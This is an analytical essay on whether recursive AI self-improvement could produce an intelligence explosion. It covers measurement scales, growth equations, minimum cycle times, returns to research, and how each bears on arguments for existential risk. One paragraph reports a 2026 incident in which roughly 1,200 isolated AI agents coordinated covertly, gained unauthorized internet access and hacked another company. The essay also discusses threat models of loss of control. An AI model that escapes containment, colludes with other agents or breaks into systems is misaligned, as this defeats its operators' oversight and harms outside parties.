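A measure can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in a thousand. If it never fails, the mean time between failures is infinite, but the system has only gone from nearly perfect to perfect at one kind of task. Ord compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of black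 holes, a quantity became infinite at the edge of the hole, and physicists took decades to establish that this came only from the choice of coordinates. Ord gives a similar warning about the time horizon, a measure of AI progress based on the length of tasks that a system can complete.

Hutter had made much the same point with chess. Suppose a program's ability *I* rises linearly from 0 to 1 over some period, where 1 is perfect play. If we measure ability by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it follows the hyperbolic law with a growth exponent of 2 and goes to infinity at the end of the period. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.500, and the same gain is just as small near 1. He allows that a tiny advantage might decide which of two competitors survives.

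Hutter's preferred definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, also has a ceiling. The formal version averages an agent's expected performance over all environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and produces a number between 0 and 1. An agent that scores above 0.001 on this scale can't become a thousand times more intelligent. Nobody knows where people fall on it. A defender who uses this measure has to express the singularity hypothesis in some other way, for example by saying how many more goals machines could achieve than people can.

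### Counting researchers instead

Many recent models avoid the problem by measuring something else. They take *A* to be the computational efficiency of AI systems, or how much work they get out of each unit of computing power. If running one AI researcher takes a thousand chips, then a better algorithm that does the same work on 500 chips lets the same data centre run twice as many researchers. The total amount of AI labour is

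$$L = C \times A$$

where *C* is the computing power available. Unlike intelligence, the number of researchers is easy to multiply. Two thousand researchers are twice as many as one thousand, and taking logarithms wouldn't make anyone doubt it.

The drawback of this solution is that the models no longer describe growth in intelligence. Ord says they describe an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers could grow without any of them becoming more intelligent. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so if that helped more. But he says the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still an important gap.

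In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a labour explosion in which AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's computing power could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands, so the research workforce would grow by about three orders of magnitude from automation alone, before any feedback loop had sped up progress. Chan and colleagues add that, even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow another hundredfold within months or years.

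These figures concern a different target, though they make the thousandfold one look much easier. Hutter considers a virtual world that uses its extra computing power only to add more minds. Each individual's intelligence stays bounded because its computing power does. The larger society might produce inventions faster, and viewed as a single organism it might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter doesn't think it is obvious that this continues as a society grows without limit.

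Ord raises a related worry about efficiency and effective compute. An AI system with unlimited effective compute could solve many problems but might still do badly where there is no clean way to rate its answers automatically. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Efficiency could therefore rise without limit while performance in some fields levelled off, so efficiency and general intelligence may not be similar measures in Ord's sense.

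The substitution is still reasonable for studying the self-improvement loop, because the loop depends on how much AI research gets done, which plausibly depends on the amount of research labour. A defender can then argue that millions of AI researchers would find ways to make AI more intelligent, whatever the right measure of intelligence is. But this argument also assumes that more labour would lead to better ideas, which doesn't follow from the number of researchers.

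### Speed and intelligence

AI researchers could also become faster rather than more numerous. Hutter, like Chalmers, treats speed and intelligence as different things. If a virtual world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, nothing would change for the inhabitants, except that the outside world would seem to slow down if they could see it. Outsiders would see everything happen faster, but the inhabitants would make the same decisions as before.

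When only the inhabitants speed up, they can think longer about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. When only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitants get more information for each action but have less time to think about it.

How much a given increase in speed raises intelligence therefore depends on the task. In tic-tac-toe, more speed doesn't help a player who already knows the perfect strategy. In chess, data from Thompson and colleagues suggest that a tenfold increase in computing speed adds about 240 Elo points. Nobody has measured how much speed adds to general intelligence. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and that it's hard to say exactly why. He also admits that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw,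 because a good algorithm turns extra computing power into better decisions.

Some defenders don't think they need to distinguish faster thinking from deeper thinking. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) counts both as gains in intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel consider deeper thinking harder to achieve and possibly subject to limits that nobody yet understands. Hardware has a long record of getting faster, and they argue that even human-level creativity would be more effective at a thousand times the speed.

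### How large a rise the hypothesis needs

Loosemore and Goertzel are unusual in giving a number. They focus mainly on a rise from human-level AI to a system with 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, or two to three orders of magnitude. They concede that no precise, objective measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range, so they explain these numbers in terms of how fast discoveries are made. A thousandfold rise would mean that AI systems make discoveries and inventions a thousand times as fast as people do now.

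They illustrate this with an AI scientist who goes from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day, assuming that the whole gain is in speed of thought. A day at a thousand times human speed contains about 2.7 years of thinking. Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, so three or four days would be closer, which is still striking. The rate of discovery is a better unit than undefined intelligence, although using it requires deciding how many small discoveries count as much as one theory of relativity. It also sets a demanding target, because faster thinking alone can't produce a thousandfold increase in discoveries where research has to wait for experiments.

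Loosemore and Goertzel say that even a century-long climb to the thousandfold level would be an explosion of sorts. That climb would require growth of only about 7% a year. It would transform the world, but it wouldn't be quick by the standards of Bostrom or even Chalmers.

Chalmers asks for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This standard contains no numbers, but applying it requires a way to compare the sizes of two gaps. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If equal gaps are equal differences, the machine must score at least 199, about twice the human score. If they are equal ratios, it must score at least 10,000, a hundred times the human score. Loosemore and Goertzel use a similar comparison with mice and cockroaches but decline to say exactly how far below us those animals are.

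Other targets don't require a unit of intelligence. Ord imagines that AI speeds up AI research by a constant factor of ten. If people alone would have taken capabilities along some path *A*(*t*), the new path is *A*(10*t*), and each year brings a decade's worth of ordinary progress. This compares times, not amounts of intelligence, so the result is the same on every scale of intelligence. People only need to be able to recognise the system that would otherwise have taken them ten years to build. The definition used by Chan and colleagues, in which an intelligence explosion compresses years of AI advances into months or less, also needs no unit of intelligence.

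A tenfold speed-up can still produce a very large rise in capability if progress at the ordinary speed would have continued for long enough. If some measure of capability would have doubled every two years for 20 years, then at ten times the speed it rises about a thousandfold in two years, even though its growth rate jumps only once. But the speed-up doesn't raise the limit on capability, so if the measure would have levelled off after a fourfold gain, it will still level off there, but sooner.

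### Which arguments about risk need which target

Thorstad's dispute with the defenders matters partly because the singularity hypothesis is a premise of the best-known argument for existential risk from AI. Thorstad attributes this argument to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In this argument, superintelligence emerges within months or even days, so one project gets far enough ahead to dominate the world. Its AI system has "cognitive superpowers" and can impose its will on humanity. Two further premises are the orthogonality thesis, that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources. The conclusion is that, without major corrective measures, humanity may suffer a catastrophe from which it can't recover.

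This argument needs the strong target, a rise in intelligence that is both large and fast. If a large rise took a century, other projects could keep up and governments could respond. A quick rise that stopped at ten times human intelligence might not be enough for one system to overpower everyone else.

Some later authors, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argue without relying on the singularity hypothesis that AI poses an existential risk. Thorstad commends this approach but thinks their arguments face three hurdles.

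One hurdle is dominance, which means showing that a single system would end up in control. This takes more argument when powerful AI emerges more slowly, because rivals have more time to compete and people have more time to learn. Ord's speed-up lowers this hurdle somewhat. Suppose a measure of capability rises tenfold a year and the second-best developer is three months behind. The leader's system is then about 1.8 times as capable. If progress becomes ten times as fast for both and the rival stays three months behind, the leader's system is more than 300 times as capable. But the rival's lag in calendar time might also shrink when everything moves faster.

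The argument must also show that AI systems would have enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith relies on abilities such as hacking, persuasion, making money and gaining access to weapons, which are more ordinary than Bostrom's superpowers. Thorstad asks how these would destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, rather than cause a serious disaster. He notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

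An incident in July 2026 bears on both hurdles. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents, from a group of roughly 1,200 that were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that many AI systems of limited ability can act together against their operators' intentions without a single superintelligence leading them. But it was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, so it doesn't meet Thorstad's demand for an account of how one would happen.

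Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase risk, and their requirements differ. For AI to advance faster than society adapts, it only has to advance quickly. An AI system that makes both viruses and vaccines easier to design could still increase the danger, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to each person. Loss of control, as they describe it, requires AI systems to do so much of the research that people no longer have the opportunity or expertise to find problems in it. A large, fast AI workforce could cause this without being vastly more intelligent than people. The most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, would also require systems powerful enough to prevail against human resistance, though not necessarily a thousand times as intelligent as we are.

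Their third concern, that a state or company could escape the checks on its power, depends on the gap between competitors. Existing checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. This concern comes closest to the strong target, but an enormous advantage in AI labour might be enough without an equally large advantage in intelligence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

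Thorstad's remaining hurdle is urgency. If the danger lies far in the future, safety research on today's systems may not apply to future AI, just as safety methods for the logic-based programs of earlier decades may be of little use for today's neural networks. Later generations may also be richer and better informed. This is a good objection to arguments about powerful AI in the distant future, but a much weaker one against Chan and colleagues, who think AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years. Someone who gives up the claim of a thousandfold rise in intelligence doesn't have to expect powerful AI any later.

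## Which growth laws keep growth fast, and how short an improvement cycle can get

Growth stays fast through a thousandfold rise if the growth rate holds up, or at least doesn't fall much, as capability increases. In the basic growth law,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

this depends on the growth exponent *p*. The relative growth rate is $kA^{p-1}$, which falls as capability rises whenever *p* is below 1. In every row of the table, the first doubling takes one year.

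| *p* | Growth rate after a thousandfold rise, relative to the start | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 74 years | never |
| 0.9 | half | 14 years | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | double | 7.4 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | four times | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | a thousand times | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if *p* is above 1, but the time it takes to rise a thousandfold changes gradually as *p* crosses 1. With *p* = 0.9, growth slows throughout, yet the thousandfold rise still takes only 14 years. The starting speed matters just as much. If the first doubling took ten years, the thousandfold rise would take 74 years even with *p* = 1.1. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, are meant to show whether *p* is above or below 1, but knowing that doesn't settle whether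 the singularity hypothesis is true. The answer also depends on how fast growth is at the start and whether *p* stays the same as capability rises.

If *p* stays the same, each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a series that *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail. In that series, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to *p* = 1.39. The first nine doublings take about 17 months, and the infinitely many that remain take less than two more months in total.

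In Li and colleagues' version of this series, each improvement doubles capability, but the wait for the next one is random, with the same average as before. The randomness doesn't affect whether capability becomes infinite in their model, but it makes the timing much less certain. Capability becomes infinite after 19 months on average, with a 90% probability that this takes between about 10 and 32 months. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

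### Between exponential growth and infinity

Nothing guarantees that AI progress follows a power of *A*. Ord therefore lets the speed of improvement be any function of current capability:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

Rising by a small amount *dA* takes a time of *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If this integral is finite, capability goes to infinity at time *t\**. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, which mathematicians already knew as Osgood's condition. The function *f* also has to stay above zero everywhere, because capability can't climb past a level at which improvement stops.

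For the basic growth law, the integral converges whenever *p* is greater than 1, so growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity. Other laws don't have this property. Ord's main example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the relative growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral diverges, so *A* is finite at every date. The solution is a double exponential, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. The earlier example of a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year follows this law, apart from a constant that sets the speed. It passes 2,000, a thousandfold rise, after about three and a half years.

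Ord suggests that such a law could arise if AI researchers each become slightly more productive as their population grows, because they can draw on each other's work. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the population *A*, total progress is proportional to *A* log *A*. Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But among continuous laws, the range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time is narrow. Raising log *A* to any power greater than 1 makes the integral converge, and a little duplicated effort could slow growth to below an exponential.

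### What growth at one level shows about growth at another

The blow-up condition depends on *f* at every level of capability, including those that no AI system has reached, so data from lower levels can't settle it. Compare

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.5A^{1.2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = 0.5A^{1.2}\left(1-\frac{A}{1000}\right)$$

with both starting at *A* = 1. Without the factor in brackets, *A* reaches 10 after about 3.7 years, and on the way its growth rate climbs from 50% to 79% a year. Up to that point, the factor lowers the speed of growth by at most 1%. It delays the arrival at 10 by about five days, which no existing measurement of AI progress could detect. Yet without it *A* goes to infinity in year 10, and with it *A* levels off at 1,000.

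Even with the ceiling, *A* passes 900 within nine years, so a defender might be happy with either outcome. But a much lower ceiling can be just as hard to detect if it takes effect more suddenly. If the factor in brackets is 1 − (*A*/32)⁴ instead, growth at *A* = 10 is still less than 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, but *A* never gets past 32.

Data can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose *p* is 0.9 until *A* reaches 10 and 1.5 after that. Measurements taken before *A* reached 10 would show growth slowing, but *A* would still go to infinity.

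Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of *f*, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He would still count an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also recommends watching how the exponent changes as capability rises. With the ceiling at 1,000, the effective exponent falls from 1.20 at the start to 1.19 at *A* = 10 and 1.09 at *A* = 100. An observer with good data would get some warning from this trend, but mostly after *A* had passed 10.

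Even a clear finding that growth is accelerating would not show what kind of growth it is. In another of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite, but it would rise about 1,700-fold in 14 months.

Acceleration itself also takes time to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or ever faster. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by *ℓ*, the number that the observer must see is roughly

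$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where *z* is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error. With improvements of 5% each and *p* = 1.39, this comes to about 45 improvements, by which time capability has risen ninefold. The observer in this test already knows the initial arrival rate and the size of *ℓ* to look for. Researchers who study AI progress know neither.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes persistence part of the definition. Let *g* be the relative growth rate of AI technology, with the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. A software intelligence explosion occurs if

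$$\liminf_{A\to\infty} \frac{d\ln g}{d\ln A} > 0$$

The fraction is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when *A* rises by 1%. It has to stay above some positive number however large *A* becomes, so a temporary acceleration doesn't count. In Tadepalli's model, this condition is equivalent to *A* reaching infinity in a finite time. The condition excludes *A* log *A*, because under that law the growth rate keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage with each further 1% rise in *A*.

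This definition makes clear what local evidence leaves out, but it is stricter than the singularity hypothesis requires. A process that accelerated through six orders of magnitude and then slowed down would fail Tadepalli's test, even though it would easily be large enough for the hypothesis. A limit at infinity also can't be observed. Tadepalli can calculate one because his model assumes that the effects of better technology on efficiency and automation are equally strong at every level of technology. He acknowledges this assumption, but it takes the place of evidence for the persistence claim.

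### Why the length of a cycle matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, researchers have to find a better method, use it to build a new AI system, and put that system to work before it can contribute to further research. The generation time is how long this cycle takes.

Ord compares the process to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps, because each increase has to travel through the air before the microphone picks it up. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. Steps this short hardly matter to a listener, so a continuous equation describes the sound well enough, but steps in AI research can last months or years.

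To model this, Ord replaces the differential equation with a rule for successive systems:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If *f*(*A*) = *A*², *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, continuous growth takes *A* to infinity after one year. If growth instead happens in cycles of one year each, *A* goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This is extremely fast, but *A* is still finite at every date, because only finitely many cycles have finished by then and each adds a finite amount. Shorter cycles don't change this as long as they have some minimum length.

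To reach infinity in a finite time, the cycles themselves must keep getting shorter. Let $T_n$ be the length of the *n*th cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings. Ord's Singularity Theorem holds that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

$$\sum T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The proof has three cases. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period, so their finite gains have a finite total. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many cycles. If the cycle times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and *A* grows past every fixed level within that period.

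Cycle times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition. The roboticist Hans Moravec encountered this when he modelled machines that design their successors. If the machines of the *n*th generation work *n* times as fast as the first, the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. If they work *n*² times as fast, the total is only about 1.64.

The size of the gains matters much less for reaching infinity. Ord illustrates this with two processes, which here both start with *A* at 1 and have a first cycle of one year. In the first, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Despite these enormous gains, *A* never reaches infinity, because the cycle times add up to infinity. In the second, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*, but *A* does reach infinity.

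But the process that never becomes infinite goes 1, 2, 8, 2,048 and has risen more than a thousandfold after 22 months. The process that does become infinite takes about a century to rise that far. Ord's theorem is about whether growth becomes infinite, which can be a very poor guide to how soon a thousandfold rise will happen.

Doubling time is more useful for that purpose. It accounts for both the length of a cycle and the gain, so a one-second cycle that doubles *A* counts the same as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. Ord warns against using doubling times to look for a singularity, because they can shrink to zero even when the generation time is fixed. The same property makes them useful for studying a finite rise. Li and colleagues similarly find that, in a continuous model, a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents growth from reaching infinity in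 finite time, but growth is still doubly exponential if returns to research are high enough.

### Solomonoff's explosion with a floor

The speed explosion, with doublings after two years, one year, six months and so on, satisfies both of Ord's conditions. The series is a later simplification of a model by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, who actually assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. Solomonoff modelled the community of computer scientists as a mixture of people and machines. Let *c* be its size and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. If *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers,

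$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{4}\,c$$

More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more machine researchers. In Solomonoff's example, machines equal to the whole human research community initially cost 100 million dollars, and spending on them is 10 million a year (*R* = 0.1). The community becomes infinite after about 11 years in this model. It takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, so nearly all of the growth comes in the last year or so.

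Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He expected the community to grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. He pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies had arrived, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to continue the trend for several more orders of magnitude, but he admitted that he had only faith based on past performance for anything after that.

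If no cycle can take less than three months, the first four doublings in the simplified series take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but ten doublings take 5.25 years, compared with about 4 without the minimum. The table shows the effect of other minimum cycle times.

| Shortest possible cycle | First thousandfold rise | Next thousandfold rise |
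|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.0 years | 1.4 days |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 10 months |
| 3 months | 5.25 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 20 years |

Any floor on cycle length rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it still allows a thousandfold rise, and a floor of a few months hardly delays the first one. It delays the next one much more, as the second column of times shows. A three-month floor stretches that rise from less than two days, the kind of sudden jump that makes the singularity sound so strange, to two and a half years.

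These figures assume that every cycle doubles the speed. With the three-month floor, if each cycle after the fourth raised speed by 10% instead of doubling it, the first thousandfold rise would take almost 15 years. If each later cycle added only as much speed as the fourth did, growth would be linear and the same rise would take about 35 years. A sceptic who objects that cycles have a floor therefore also needs to show that the gains per cycle shrink, unless the floor is about a year or longer.

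### What stops real cycles from shrinking

AI research has feedback loops of very different lengths. Ord mentions some that take seconds, such as an AI system redesigning its own scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months. Developing a successor to EUV lithography (the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips) might take decades.

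A scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the shortest of these loops does not give the generation time for AI research as a whole. An AI system that kept rewriting its scaffold might find some improvements, but Ord thinks they would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. He expects each of the longer loops to get much shorter and then reach some minimum time.

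Training time is the most obvious limit on how short a software improvement cycle can get. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson assumes that a leading model takes about three months to train. He starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to *p* = 1.2. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing power, instead of a better model with the same amount.

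So the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and *p* falls from 1.2 to about 1.17. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if software progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. If a single software doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, and *p* would drop from 2 to 1.5.

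The delay is much larger in Davidson's simple spreadsheet models. They begin when AI has just taken over all AI research and software efficiency is doubling roughly every month, which he says is about ten times the pace in 2025. The table gives the number of months until the models reach infinity, which he takes to represent whatever limit would actually stop the process.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
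|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are larger here because the spreadsheets start with both rapid software progress and long training runs. The 20% estimate assumes that developers have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so that training takes up less of the cycle by the time AI does all the research. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle when the switch to full automation is sudden than when it is gradual. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs shorten beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

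Forethought published this as a rough research note, and some of its simplifications affect its results. The 20% estimate treats research and training as separate steps, but developers can look for better algorithms while a model is training, so the estimate is too pessimistic about speed. The spreadsheets, however, assume that a single long training run can adopt each better algorithm as it arrives. Having to train every new model from scratch would cause more delay.

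The 20% estimate also assumes that training time can keep halving, which requires developers to spread the work over enough chips at once. Ord doubts that this can go on forever and expects training times to reach a minimum. He is probably right, but software efficiency might rise a thousandfold before they do. In Davidson's central case, training time halves only once for every six doublings of software efficiency. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold rise, a training run that took 100 days would still take about a month, so no one would need to train a leading model in a week.

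Experiments could set a longer minimum cycle time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that finding better algorithms often requires computationally expensive experiments, but they think workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Training data could also slow the cycle. Developers now rely largely on human writing and demonstrations, and a system that surpasses people would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the need for such data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

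Hardware cycles are much longer, since new chip factories take years to build. If a cycle of chip production can't take less than two years and each cycle doubles capability, a thousandfold rise takes at least 20 years. Anyone who expects chip production to sustain a quick explosion must show either that cycles can be much shorter or that each one brings far more than a doubling.

### How an explosion might unfold

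Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, each cycle gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the cycles are near their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches its ceiling, wherever that is.

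This sequence depends on each cycle improving AI by about the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible but doesn't try to establish. It also depends on cycle times reaching their minimum before capability nears its ceiling. Otherwise, the period of fast exponential growth never happens.

That period could matter more than the acceleration before it. In the example with a three-month floor, growth accelerates for 3.75 years but produces only a sixteenfold rise, or four doublings. The other six of the ten doublings take the next year and a half, at a constant growth rate. A defender could therefore be wrong that growth keeps accelerating and still be right about a thousandfold rise, if fast exponential growth lasts for six more doublings.

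In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

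## Whether AI research returns enough to sustain its own growth

When AI systems do AI research, making them more efficient adds research labour, because the same chips can run more of them. But after each discovery, the next one is usually harder to make. Growth speeds up if the added labour more than makes up for the added difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

### Why ideas get harder to find

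Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer because the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. AI research has already made some easy discoveries, which can't be made again. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from.

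Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this effect in a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the product of two terms:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{effective number of researchers} \times \text{research productivity}$$

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth that each researcher produces. Their best-known example is Moore's law, and Thorstad argues against Bostrom using their figure for chip research, which rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014. Since chip density kept doubling at the same pace, productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity everywhere they looked. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, their paper set out to test a prediction of certain growth models but became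 famous for documenting this decline.

Thorstad adds figures from medicine and farming. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly at the end of the period than at the start. Each dollar therefore bought about half as much growth.

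Research productivity in this sense measures percentage growth, so it can fall even if every researcher keeps adding the same amount. It is still the right measure because the persistence claim is also about percentage growth.

### Whether AI researchers escape the problem

A defender of the singularity hypothesis might reply that these figures describe human researchers, and that AI researchers would do better. Thorstad sees a little truth in this, because human researchers have to master an ever larger stock of knowledge before they can add to it, and AI systems are very good at handling so much knowledge. But he argues that easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. He also points out that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity, and that even a slow decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

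Thorstad is right that AI researchers, like human ones, would find new ideas harder and harder to find. But his argument leaves out how many AI researchers there would be. Chip companies had to hire more people to keep Moore's law going, whereas doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers that a data centre can run.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the work required for a doubling rose eighteenfold, or about 14% from each doubling to the next. At that rate, the work required rises almost fourfold over ten doublings. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, their number would have grown about a thousandfold over the same ten doublings, and progress would have sped up greatly.

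Falling research productivity therefore isn't enough to prevent an explosion. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, growth accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. The evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that each doubling takes more work, but not that it takes at least twice as much. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, though, and AI algorithms could be less favourable.

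### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the study of Moore's law, wrote down an equation in 1995 that separates these effects. In the notation that Ord uses,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* measures how productive each researcher is.

The exponent *λ* describes duplication of effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

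The exponent *β* describes how research gets harder as technology improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *δL^λA^−β*. If *β* is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as technology improves. Growth in this model can then stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which Jones attributed to population growth.

Once AI does all the research, *L* is the amount of AI labour, which is computing power times efficiency, or *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

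$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With *C* fixed, this is the basic growth law with a growth exponent of *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates if *p* is above 1, so *λ* must be larger than *β*. The returns to research, *r*, are the ratio of the two:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Growth therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 1. When nobody duplicates anyone's work, *λ* is 1 and the formula simplifies to *p* = 2 − 1/*r*.

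If *λ* is 1, Jones's equation implies that *A^β* rises in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies *A* by 2^(1/*β*), which is 2^*r*, so efficiency doubles *r* times. With *r* = 2, for example, it doubles twice. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long.

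The table assumes that *λ* is 1, that *r* stays constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| *r* | *p* | Work per doubling, relative to the one before | Time per doubling, relative to the one before | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.83 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 20.6 years |
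| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1,023 years |

Values of *r* well below 1 make a thousandfold rise hopeless on any timescale that matters here.

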